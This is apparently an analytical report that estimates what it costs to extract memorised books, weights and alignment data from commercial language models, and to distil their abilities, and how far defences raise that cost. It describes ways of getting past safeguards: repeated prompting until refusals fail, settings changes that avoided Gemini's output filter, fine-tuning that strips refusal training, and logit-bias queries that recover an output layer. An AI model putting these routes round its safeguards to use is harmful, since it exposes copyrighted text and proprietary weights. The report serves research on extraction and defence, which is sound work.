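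Fewer, longer replies reduce resending, which is one reason Grok was cheaper. Claude averaged 246 tokens per reply and needed about nine times as many requests as Grok to produce a similar amount of text.

Gemini's recorded input was only 207,589 tokens, about twice its output, whereas resending all the earlier text with each request would have taken about 8.9 million. The requests may have carried only recent text, or the records may be missing some tokens. The bills give some support to the second explanation, because all the Gemini runs on this book together cost 70 times as much as the best one but used only 24 times as many recorded tokens.

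The cost of the Claude runs is also approximate, because Anthropic's bills gave daily totals, which the researchers divided among each day's runs according to the tokens used. The resulting rates cluster around $3.06 and $4.11 per million tokens, and the researchers mention an unexplained charge for long requests. The *Harry Potter* run is in the higher group and would have cost about $89 at the lower rate.

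At November 2026 list prices, the same number of tokens would cost about $237 on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's caching discount could reduce to about $34. On Claude Haiku 5.5, they would cost about $3, ignoring the higher rate for very long prompts and the cost of any reasoning. These estimates don't predict whether either model would reproduce the book.

A newspaper article costs far less to recover because there is so little text to resend. At Claude's rate of about 1.5 tokens per word, a 1,000-word article would take six or seven replies of the same size. The whole exchange would use around 5,000 or 6,000 tokens and cost a few cents. The price hardly matters at that length, and recovery depends on whether the model has memorised the article.

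### Most runs recovered very little

The first *Harry Potter* book was an unusually good target. The study gives detailed results for 45 combinations of book and model, and in 34 of them near-verbatim recall was 10% or less. Gemini exceeded 10% only on that book, and Grok only on that book and *The Great Gatsby*. Claude produced the widest range of results:

| Book | Near-verbatim recall from Claude | Cost | Cost per thousand words recovered |
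|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 97.5% | $39.85 | $0.85 |
| *1984* | 95.5% | $113.12 | $1.18 |
| *Frankenstein* | 94.3% | $55.41 | $0.84 |
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 92.3% | $119.97 | $1.58 |
| *The Hobbit* | 70.2% | $134.87 | $2.02 |
| *Harry Potter and the Goblet of Fire* | 35.6% | $133.12 | $1.88 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 32.6% | $140.52 | $4.31 |
| *The Catcher in the Rye* | 10.1% | $11.17 | $1.51 |
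| *A Game of Thrones* | 5.6% | $124.49 | $7.54 |
| *Beloved* | 2.0% | $189.20 | $97 |
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 0.8% | $152.46 | $141 |
| *Catch-22* | 0.1% | $69.25 | $285 |

The most expensive run on the list recovered 2% of *Beloved*. A customer pays for every token whether or not it matches the book, and a model can keep generating text for hundreds of requests after it has stopped following the original. Averaged over all twelve books, the Claude runs cost $2.67 per thousand words recovered. That is probably a better guide than the *Harry Potter* figure to what an attacker would pay without knowing which books the model had memorised, although this sample was already skewed towards memorised books.

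Some runs on Grok failed more badly. The researchers spent $167.76 on *The Hunger Games* and recovered 2,344 words. They spent $26.32 on *Beloved* and recovered none. Across the four models, the requests to continue cost about $2,370 in all, including the extra runs on Gemini and GPT-4.1.

An attacker who didn't own the book would also have trouble telling whether the extraction had worked. Grok wrote 251,025 words when given the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, and 3,749 of them matched the novel. The researchers noticed that the unmatched text from all four models often used the right characters, themes and plot, so it could easily pass for the original. Even the best results were not clean copies. Claude's version of *The Great Gatsby*, for example, repeats long stretches of the text.

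The researchers say their results don't rank the models. They mostly report one run for each book and model, and they adjusted the settings separately for each model to extract more text. GPT-4.1's low scores are therefore poor evidence that it had memorised less than the others. In an early trial, they extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* from the ChatGPT website, which they couldn't reliably do through the API.

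By 29 November 2025, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat application. The researchers checked again on 9 December, 90 days after telling the companies about the method, and it still worked on some of the systems they had tested.

### Why some books come out and others don't

The best evidence on recovering whole books comes from open models, where researchers can calculate every passage's extraction probability. Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books from Books3 on 14 open models, in more than 3,000 experiments. They started a new test passage every ten characters to find memorised stretches wherever they began. They counted a passage if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of completing it exactly.

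Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost in full, including *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book. When the researchers gave it just the first few words of *Harry Potter*, they recovered a nearly perfect copy of the novel. These are also the two copyrighted books that were extracted almost in full from Claude.

The researchers could also reproduce the copy they extracted from Llama, because they could run the model themselves and use beam search. A customer of a production model usually has to accept whatever continuation the service returns.

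A continuation attack needs an unbroken stretch of memorized text. In the passage tests, the researcher supplies the true text before every passage, so a forgotten page doesn't affect the next one. In a continuation attack, the model's output becomes part of the next prompt, so if the model invents text for a forgotten page, it may never return to the actual text of the book.

*The Da Vinci Code* seems to fit this explanation. Llama 3.1 70B memorised far more of it than anyone could practically extract. In the production study, Claude produced 0.8% of the novel, and Gemini and Grok produced none. The production models may have memorised less of it than Llama did, so the comparison is only suggestive.

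Popularity helps explain which books models memorise. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) compared the amount recovered from each of 81 copyrighted books with the book's number of ratings on Goodreads. The rank correlation was 0.704, where 1 would mean that the two orderings were identical. This is probably because well-known books have more copies and quotations online.

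Quotations on the web may not fully explain the copying. Liu and colleagues took the 50 longest copied runs from each book and searched for them in two collections of web text totalling more than 8 trillion tokens. About 61% of the runs, and about 90% of those longer than 150 words, were missing. Because 80 of the 81 books appear in Books3 or Library Genesis, both pirated collections, the researchers suspect that developers trained on complete copies.

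That seems likely, but the evidence is weaker than the 90% figure suggests. When the web search ignored capitalization and punctuation, it found all but about 13% of the longest runs.

Three models from different companies also yielded much the same books, with correlations of at least 0.90 between their scores. An attacker who recovers a book from one model therefore has good reason to try to extract it from another. But those models had received extra training beforehand, which changes what an attacker can recover.

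### Paying to train the model further

Several companies sell a fine-tuning API, which lets customers train a production model further on their own examples. Businesses use it to teach a model their style or tasks, but researchers have found that it can also undo some of the training that keeps a model from reciting text.

Nasr and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make ChatGPT behave more like a base model. The fine-tuned model produced training text in more than 23% of attempts. By their count, it emitted copied text over 900 times as often as the ordinary chat model given the same kind of prompt, compared with a 150-fold increase from their unusual prompt.

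With the fine-tuned model, Nasr and colleagues could also reconstruct particular news articles and parts of books by supplying the beginning of the document, which their untargeted attack could not do. The fine-tuning runs cost $33, but an attacker pays that only once and then pays only for queries, however many documents they target. The researchers thought this weakness would be harder to fix than the one OpenAI had patched, because a fix would require significant changes to the fine-tuning service.

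In March 2026, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose, much as an ordinary commercial writing assistant might be trained to do. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from books that were not in the fine-tuning examples, and collected 100 replies for each excerpt.

For 30 of the 81 books, the models had been fine-tuned on other works by the same author. For the other 51, they had been fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami. Surprisingly, matches covered an average of 48.5% of the words in these 51 books, compared with 35.2% in the same-author tests. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.4% over all 81 books and never copied more than 26 words in a row.

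Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as fine-tuning on Murakami's in a test on *The Handmaid's Tale*, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. Liu and colleagues argue that the models had almost certainly seen Woolf's novels in their original training, and that training them on familiar text again restores their ability to reproduce other text learned at the same time.

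A test on Llama 3.1 405B supports the idea that the model had memorized the text before fine-tuning. Meta has published both the base version and a version trained to follow instructions. Coverage was 92% in the base version but only 10.5% to 24.5% in the instruction-trained version. Fine-tuning the instruction-trained version on Murakami raised its coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

### How much text the fine-tuned models gave up

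These coverage figures aren't comparable to near-verbatim recall. Liu and colleagues count matches as short as five words and combine the matches from all 100 replies to every summary. Five-word matches are common in English. When they scored the fine-tuned models' output against unrelated books, average coverage was still 11.1%, so roughly the first 11 points of any score mean very little.

They also break the coverage down by length, which is more informative. In the books by other authors, 76.6% of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 words or more. So on average, about 2.7% of a book came out in runs of at least 50 words:

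48.5% × 5.6% ≈ 2.7%

A few books were far above that average. GPT-4o's replies covered 91.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, and runs of at least 50 words covered 68.9% of it. For *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*, the share in such runs was 43.6%. The longest runs in the study were over 460 words.

Both studies tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on *The Da Vinci Code*, and their results show how much the choice of measure matters. The continuation method recovered nothing from the novel. After fine-tuning, matches covered 47.7% of it, but the longest copied run in any single reply was 59 words. The continuation study's 100-word minimum would probably have excluded much of that 47.7%. The fine-tuned model had clearly memorised some of the book, but its replies did not amount to a readable copy.

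*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* describes methods that use many tokens but gives no prices, so the cost here is an estimate. The researchers tested about 24,400 excerpts of 300 to 500 words from the 81 books, or roughly 300 excerpts per book. With 100 replies to each summary, the output is about 12 million words, or 16 million tokens, per book. At $10 per million output tokens, the November 2026 price of GPT-6 Sol, that output would cost about $160 per book, not including fine-tuning and input. This is slightly more than the Claude run on *Harry Potter* cost, and for most books it would recover far less continuous text.

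### Did the summaries give the text away?

GPT-4o wrote the plot summaries in the fine-tuning study from the books, aiming for about half the length of each excerpt and keeping the names and the order of events. A model might produce some matching phrases by following such detailed summaries, without having memorised anything.

Liu and colleagues accounted for this by removing, before scoring, any matching run of words that also appeared in the prompt. They also compared the longest copied run with four measures of how much each summary had in common with its excerpt, such as the share of names it kept. Over 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, all the correlations were between −0.04 and 0.09, so summaries that revealed more of the text did not lead to noticeably more copying.

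This reply is good but incomplete, because every summary in the study was detailed. The correlations show that small differences in detail hardly mattered, but the study didn't test what the models would do with a two-line blurb.

Stronger evidence comes from the unmodified GPT-4o, which received the same summaries and wrote scenes with the right events in different words. The summaries alone were therefore not enough to produce the copying. The fine-tuned models also often copied text from a different part of the book than the summary described, and the summary is unlikely to have supplied that wording. This happened in 39.9% of copied runs longer than 20 words for the fine-tuned GPT-4o, 21.1% for Gemini and 14.3% for DeepSeek.

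The summaries affect the price much more. In the study, writing them required the book, as did picking out the real passages from 100 different replies. Someone without the book would need a description about half as long as the novel, and would have no sure way to tell which replies were accurate. Buying the paperback would be cheaper for anyone who only wants to read the novel. Authors and publishers, who already have the text, can use the method to test whether a model has memorised their books.

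## Can the same money recover the model's weights or abilities?

Besides memorised documents, queries can recover some of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the examples that developers used to shape its behaviour. Another developer can also copy that behaviour by training a second model on the first one's answers. In 2024, researchers recovered one layer from each of two small OpenAI models for under $20. No published attack has recovered a whole production model, and the largest known campaign to copy a model's abilities would have cost millions of dollars at ordinary prices.

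### One layer for under $20

At each step, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. It then multiplies this vector by a grid of weights, the output matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of scores. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

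The scores therefore can't vary independently, and Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, turned this into an attack. A toy model with four tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers shows how it works. Suppose three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5). The attacker sees only the last three columns of this table:

| Token | Weights (secret) | Scores, prompt 1 | Scores, prompt 2 | Scores, prompt 3 |
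|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| D | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Token D's score for the second prompt, for example, is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The scores for prompt 3 are twice those for prompt 1 plus those for prompt 2, and the scores for any fourth prompt would also be a mixture of the first two columns. The rank is the number of columns that are not mixtures of the others. Here it is two, so the hidden vector must have two numbers.

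The first two columns of scores also give the attacker a distorted copy of the output matrix. Each row of the copy, such as (0, 5) for token D, is the secret row multiplied by the same two-by-two grid, which contains the first two hidden vectors. The attacker doesn't know that grid, so the copy is correct only up to a linear transformation. More queries wouldn't help, because a model with every output weight doubled and every hidden number halved would produce the same scores.

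In a real model, rounding errors prevent any column from being an exact mixture of the others, so Carlini and colleagues used singular value decomposition, a standard technique that measures how much each independent direction contributes to the data. The contributions drop sharply once the number of directions passes the true hidden size. On Pythia 1.4B, whose hidden vector has 2,048 numbers, the drop appeared after slightly more than 2,048 lists of scores. The method was right to within one on five of six open models. It gave 757 for GPT-2 Small instead of 768, apparently because that model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

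No production API returned a full list of scores. But OpenAI's API gave the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, and it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, a feature called logit bias. With both features, the researchers could rebuild the list four scores at a time. A model with LLaMA 7B's dimensions would take

4,096 × 32,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 33 million queries

That sounds like a lot, but each query can be as short as two tokens.

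| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the hidden size | Cost of recovering the output matrix |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had approved the experiment and confirmed that all the sizes were correct (1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage). The researchers did not run the full attack on the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, to keep their weights secure, so the prices for those models are estimates. The often-quoted $2,000 is for the text-completion model. The chat model's price is four times as high, probably because its format adds about seven tokens to a query that otherwise needs two.

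### Why the attack stops there

The output matrix holds a small share of a model's weights, about 2% in LLaMA 7B (131 million weights) and 0.4% in LLaMA 65B (262 million). Knowing the hidden size helps a competitor guess how large the whole model is, but Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the matrix itself.

The attack works because the model's last step is a plain multiplication. The layers below it also apply non-linear functions, so their outputs are not simple mixtures of one another, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to them. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that no method could recover those layers' weights exactly, because many different sets of weights produce identical outputs. In a toy model with a hidden size of 64, Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one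 lower-layer matrix without altering any output.

The 87.5% figure follows from the design of the toy model, whose inputs used only 8 of the 64 available dimensions. Inputs that used more dimensions would leave fewer weights free, and Khilar leaves a proof for realistic models to future work. The argument also matters less to a thief who only wants a working copy, since any set of weights that gives the same outputs would do.

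After the researchers disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. One remedy the paper suggests is to stop customers from using logit bias and token probabilities in the same query. The attack is about ten times cheaper with both, so this change alone would have raised the $2,000 estimate to around $20,000. The prices in the table are for the APIs as they were in January 2024.

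### Getting back the examples that shaped a model

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it on sample questions and answers, which they usually regard as a competitive asset. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, found that open models can reproduce these examples. They mainly studied OLMo 2, because its developers published the 939,000 examples used in the first stage of alignment. They generated a million samples from the 13-billion-parameter version and looked for the closest match to each in the published set.

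The result depended on how they judged similarity. The usual method counts the character edits needed to turn one text into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer text)

With a threshold of 0.9, which Google had used for Gemini 2.5, almost nothing counted as memorised. The researchers then used an embedding model, which converts each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Multiplying two lists together number by number and adding up the results gives a score close to 1 when the texts mean nearly the same thing. Using a threshold of 0.95 for this score, they concluded that edit counting had missed at least nine-tenths of the extractable data.

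In one case, OLMo 2 produced a multiple-choice arithmetic problem with the same question, correct answer and working as a training example, but different wrong options. The two problems had an edit-based similarity of 0.699 and an embedding score of 0.986. Most people would call the output a copy, and it would be just as useful for training as the original.

The embedding count is still weaker evidence than a 50-token match. The researchers chose the threshold by reading examples and did not measure how often unseen text passes it. Scores were also high with a more generic prompt, averaging 0.857 between the model's output and its nearest training example, compared with 0.892 for the prompt they used. Some of the matches above 0.95 could be new questions of a very common type.

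The extracted examples mostly worked as training data, which is what matters to a competitor. Barbero and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 to filter and tidy the text, then trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on about 930,000 examples. The resulting model scored within five percentage points of one trained on the original examples on seven of eight standard tests. On the eighth, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, it scored 50.3% and the model trained on the originals scored 66.2%.

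The extracted set contained about 850 million tokens. Generating that many would cost $425 at Claude Haiku 5.5's list price and $8,500 at GPT-6 Sol's, not counting discarded samples. These figures only indicate scale, because the method relies on controlling the markers that separate turns in a conversation, and companies that sell access to closed models insert those markers themselves. Barbero and colleagues say the attack does not immediately apply to such models.

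They also found copies of problems used in reinforcement learning, where a model practises on questions and is rewarded for good answers. This was more surprising, because the model isn't trained to reproduce the questions. Yet this training raised the probability of the model producing some of them from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. At $0.0005 a query, a 95% chance of seeing one of these questions would cost $150 after the training, compared with $150 million before it.

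### Copying abilities through the API

Someone who wants only a model's abilities doesn't need its weights or its original training examples. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". According to the legal think tank LawAI, this traditionally meant teaching the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible output. The term now also covers training on ordinary prompts and answers, which any customer can collect. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The disputes are about distilling somebody else's model without permission.

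In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*.

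By September, Anthropic was attributing a much larger number of exchanges to Alibaba, the radio station WDEZ reported. The new count was more than 151 million between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At that peak, each account averaged about one request every 100 seconds. This count overlaps in time with the earlier count, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

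None of these accounts gives a price, so any estimate needs assumptions. If an exchange used 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, at $3 and $15 per million respectively, it would cost 1.8 cents. The input rate is close to what the researchers who extracted *Harry Potter* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet paid. Much of the traffic involved coding and tool use, where a request often includes a long history, so the last column assumes 20,000 input tokens per exchange, which raises the cost to 7.5 cents.

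| Developer accused | Exchanges | Cost with short prompts | Cost with long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | $2,700 | $11,000 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | $61,000 | $255,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | $234,000 | $975,000 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 29 million | $522,000 | $2.2 million |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | $2.7 million | $11.3 million |

The true bills could be well outside these ranges. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* mentions Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which sell at very different prices. A joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, published the same month by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges". That is consistent with an average of thousands of tokens per exchange, but we can't infer much more from it. The agencies also say the companies saved money by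 buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. A heavily used subscription can cost far less than paying by the token.

Queries are also only part of the expense. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry group, says that the student's abilities depend partly on the computing power available to train it. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. If Anthropic's count is anywhere near complete, DeepSeek's fees for Claude would have added less than 1% to that figure. The agencies' objection makes more sense if it refers to what the data would have cost to produce independently, or to data from other companies' models.

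### How good is the evidence?

Nearly all the numbers come from companies that say they are the victims, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic linked the accounts to particular developers through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. That is reasonable evidence of who sent the traffic, but it doesn't show what every exchange was for. Anthropic itself says that proxy services, which resell access to Claude, mix distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

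The agencies' advisory also has a list of distilled models that can't be right as written. It includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, and R1 came out in early 2025. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

Less detail is available so far from the accused companies' side. Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Tian called the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese technology and said that distillation is common throughout the industry. The second point is true and a fair reply to anyone who treats distillation as theft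 in itself, but it doesn't address the fake accounts. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

There is also no public measurement of how much these campaigns improved the student models. Some outputs are evidently more useful for training than others. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes an operation that targeted its models' hidden reasoning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) summarises a later OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security tasks, in which students trained on exact reasoning outperformed those trained on summaries.

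Hidden reasoning has also become harder to extract. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal test, extraction attempts succeeded 54% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts are independent, an attacker would need an average of 500 per success, up from about two. A distiller who can see only final answers still gets something useful, but probably needs more answers to teach another model the same skill.

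### What $300 buys on a narrow task

At 1.8 cents an exchange, $300 buys about 16,700 examples. That is a ninth of the number attributed to DeepSeek and about one nine-thousandth of Alibaba's larger total, and it is too few to copy a leading model's general abilities. With a cheaper teacher model, Claude Haiku 5.5, $300 would buy 500,000 examples of the same length at list price, ignoring the cost of any reasoning.

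A set of this size can be enough to copy a single skill. Barbero and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 57,000 maths problems by reinforcement learning, then generated 100,000 samples from it. They filtered these down to 57,000 and used them to train a fresh copy of the same base model, which did about as well as the first model on four maths tests. Under the assumptions above, 100,000 samples would cost $60 from Haiku 5.5 and $1,800 at the rates used for the campaigns, not including the cost of filtering and training.

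This suggests that copying on a small budget can work, but the teacher and the student were the same size and started from the same base model, so the student only had to learn a skill that an identical model had already learned. A small model might gain much less from 57,000 answers by a far stronger teacher, particularly on problems that are too hard for it.

Converting documents is an easier case. *The distillation panic*, from the newsletter Interconnects, gives the example of olmOCR, a specialised model that turns PDF files into clean text. A developer can buy a batch of examples from a commercial API, train a small model on them, and use that model to convert documents in bulk. The developer pays the API provider only for the first batch, however many pages the small model converts.

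## How much do defences add to the attacker's bill?

A defence can raise the price of a query, lower the amount of text each query yields, or reduce the total that any number of queries could recover. Changes to price and yield work as multipliers:

cost = amount of text wanted × price per query ÷ text per query

A defence that doubles the price of each query or halves the data it yields doubles the attacker's bill, which a determined attacker can pay. But spending more doesn't help once the attacker has recovered all the data available.

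Providers seldom raise prices to deter attackers, because ordinary customers would pay more too. They can withdraw a feature that makes an attack cheap, as OpenAI and Google did to protect their models' weights. Most other defences reduce how much data an attacker recovers from the same queries.

### A refusal that fails once in a thousand tries

If a model refuses to recite text but complies once in every 1,000 tries, and each query costs $0.0005, an attacker will spend an average of 50 cents to get past the refusal. Spending $1.50 gives a 95% chance of success.

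If the model keeps complying for the rest of the conversation, the attacker pays the $1.50 only once. If it is just as likely to refuse each later query, the refusals multiply the cost of the whole attack. The last column below shows the cost for a passage that the model would return once in 100 queries if it never refused. All amounts are for a 95% chance of success.

| How often the refusal fails | Cost of getting past it once | Cost of the passage if every query faces it |
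|---|---|---|
| Always | nothing | 15 cents |
| 1 in 10 | 1.5 cents | $1.50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.50 | $150 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $150 | $15,000 |

The 2025 tests on whole books were closer to the middle column. For the first *Harry Potter* novel, *Extracting books from production language models* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied after 258 attempts and GPT-4.1 after 5,179. Claude then continued the text to the end of the book.

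Those attempts cost very little. If every reply had run to 1,000 tokens, the 258 from Claude would have cost about $4 at $15 per million output tokens, compared with $119.97 for the rest of the Claude run. On the same assumption, the GPT-4.1 replies would have cost about $41 at the researchers' rate of $8 per million. The true GPT-4.1 figure was probably nearer $3, because the attacker pays by the token and a refusal is usually only a sentence or two long.

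The number of attempts also varied widely between books. Claude took 6 attempts for *A Game of Thrones* and GPT-4.1 took 7,842, but for *The Hobbit* they took 23 and 24. The researchers say that GPT-4.1 almost always needed far more attempts, often 10 to 1,000 times as many. That is true of six of the ten books for which attempts eventually succeeded on both models. For *The Hobbit*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, GPT-4.1 needed about as many attempts as Claude or fewer.

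Chance could explain some of this variation. If each try had an independent 1 in 258 chance of success, 95% of runs would first succeed between about the 7th try and the 950th. A single count is therefore a poor measure of how strong a refusal is.

### Stopping after one chapter

GPT-4.1's later refusal protected the book more than its first one did. The model refused to continue at the end of chapter one, after the attack had recovered about 4% of the novel, and spending more on that conversation would have recovered no more text.

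Grok 3 also copied *1984* until the 24th request, then declined to continue. By then the researchers had recovered 9,638 words for about a dollar. That was cheaper per word than their Grok run on *Harry Potter*, but more than 90% of *1984* was still missing.

Neither refusal firmly limited what the model would output. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later granted an identical one, so the apparent cap on total output was partly a lower yield per query. This inconsistency is partly why the researchers recovered more of *Harry Potter* when they retried chapter by chapter.

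To enforce a real cap, the provider would have to track how much of a book a customer had already received, across separate conversations and preferably across accounts. That is more work than training a model to refuse, but an attacker couldn't defeat it just by asking again.

### Why refusal training leaves the text in place

Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds to requests and leaves much of the memorised text in its weights. The clearest evidence comes from a completion test by Nasr and colleagues, in which gpt-3.5-turbo exactly completed only 3.5% of the passages it was known to have memorised. A related, less aligned model exactly completed 75% and came within five words of the original on 84%.

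Both models cost the same per token, so alignment made each of these passages about 21 times as expensive to recover by ordinary prompting. This is little protection, because the cost per passage rose from a small fraction of a cent to less than a cent or two.

Nasr and colleagues think the text survived fine-tuning because a model's early training usually lasts orders of magnitude longer. Other research had found that models can take several passes over new data to forget what they memorised.

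The arithmetic of token probabilities also shows how little has to change for a passage to seem to disappear. Take a 50-token passage in which the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.99, so that it returns the whole passage about 60% of the time. Now suppose that refusal training cuts the probability of the first token to 0.001 and leaves the other 49 alone:

0.001 × 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 0.0006

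The passage now appears about once in 1,600 queries, so a tester who tries a few times will probably conclude that it is gone. But if a prompt gets the model past the first token, the chance of producing the rest is again 61%. This example is simplified, since real training changes more than one probability, but it is consistent with the gap between 3.5% and 75%.

### Patching one prompt

OpenAI's fix for the ChatGPT attack blocked a particular kind of prompt. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the researchers' post about the work, distinguishes between patching an exploit, which is one way of attacking a system, and fixing the vulnerability that makes it possible. Blocking the prompt patched the exploit, but the model still had memorised text and could still be pushed out of its usual behaviour.

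OpenAI's patch may not have covered every copy of the model. After the fix, a reporter for The Decoder tried the attack on a version of gpt-3.5-turbo in Microsoft's Azure cloud and wrote that the model still responded (*Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data*).

An attacker who relied on the blocked prompt could no longer extract any data with it and had to find another method. That could take weeks of skilled work, which costs far more than $200 of queries. So a patch can be a very good defence against people who copy published attacks, but it adds nothing to the bill of someone who already has a different method.

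### Filters on the output

An output filter compares a model's reply with known text and blocks the reply if they match. Providers are well placed to do this because they can use the training data itself instead of a substitute.

The filters in the book tests were not very effective. In early trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes returned an empty reply with a link to Google's documentation about reciting copyrighted material. The researchers mostly avoided these replies by changing some settings. With all four models, they sent multiple requests to continue, sometimes hundreds, before meeting a filter, if they met one at all.

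A filter that blocks only exact copies also lets near-exact copies through. Llama 1 13B had a 71.6% chance of returning the *Great Gatsby* sentence exactly or nearly word for word. Blocking the exact version would lower that chance only to 57.3%, and the attacker would need four queries instead of three for a 95% chance of a near-exact copy.

Looser matching would catch more of these, but it would also block more legitimate replies, such as short quotations and standard software licences. A block can also save the attacker money. If a filter stops only text from the training data, an empty reply gives the attacker evidence that the model was reproducing that data, without a search of nine terabytes of web pages.

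### Limits on accounts and fine-tuning

Rate limits cap how many queries an account can send in a given time. Suppose the limit is 10,000 a day. The Claude run on *Harry Potter* took 480 continuation requests, less than a twentieth of one day's allowance. A passage with an extraction probability of one in a million needs about 3 million queries, which would take one account 300 days.

Rate limits therefore protect text well only if it is hard to extract. An attacker can get round them by opening more accounts, so their value depends on what an account costs. Finishing the 3 million queries in a day would take 300 accounts. If identity checks raised the cost of each account to $20, that would add $6,000 to a query bill of $1,500. By Anthropic's count, three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, so accounts were evidently easy to get in bulk at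 the time.

Fine-tuning services need separate limits, because $33 of fine-tuning undid much of ChatGPT's resistance to extraction. A provider could screen customers' examples for long copyrighted passages, but that screen would not block Virginia Woolf's novels, and fine-tuning on those also made a model recite memorised text.

Testing the fine-tuned model for recitation before handing it over seems more promising. A provider could also stop offering fine-tuning on its most capable models, which would block this attack route completely but deprive honest customers of a useful product.

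### Removing duplicates and training for fewer passes

The measures described so far are meant to stop a model from outputting text it has memorised. Developers can also try to reduce how much the model memorises, which leaves less for any attacker to extract.

Because repetition is the best-documented cause of memorisation, removing duplicates from the training data is an obvious step. The Pythia models allow a direct comparison, since their developers trained each size both with and without it. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each version:

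| Model | Share of output copied | Different 50-token strings found | Estimated minimum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.453% | 811,384 | 4.37 million |
| Pythia 1.4B, duplicates removed | 0.578% | 837,582 | 4.15 million |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.548% | 1,281,172 | 6.76 million |
| Pythia 6.9B, duplicates removed | 0.596% | 1,313,758 | 6.76 million |

Removing duplicates from the training data made the attack slightly cheaper. At ChatGPT's 2023 output price, a thousand copied tokens would have cost 44 cents from the original 1.4B model and 35 cents from the deduplicated one. The estimated total amount of extractable text fell by 5% for the 1.4B model and hardly at all for the larger model, but these estimates are loose lower bounds.

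Nasr and colleagues blame the coarse deduplication method but do not explain the higher copying rate. A method that removes only whole duplicate documents will miss a licence or a news paragraph that appears inside thousands of different pages. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, also removed long repeated passages within documents, and their models produced memorised text about a tenth as often.

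No kind of deduplication helps with text that appears only once in the training data. Of the runs of text that the open model Comma copied, 18% had openings that appeared only once.

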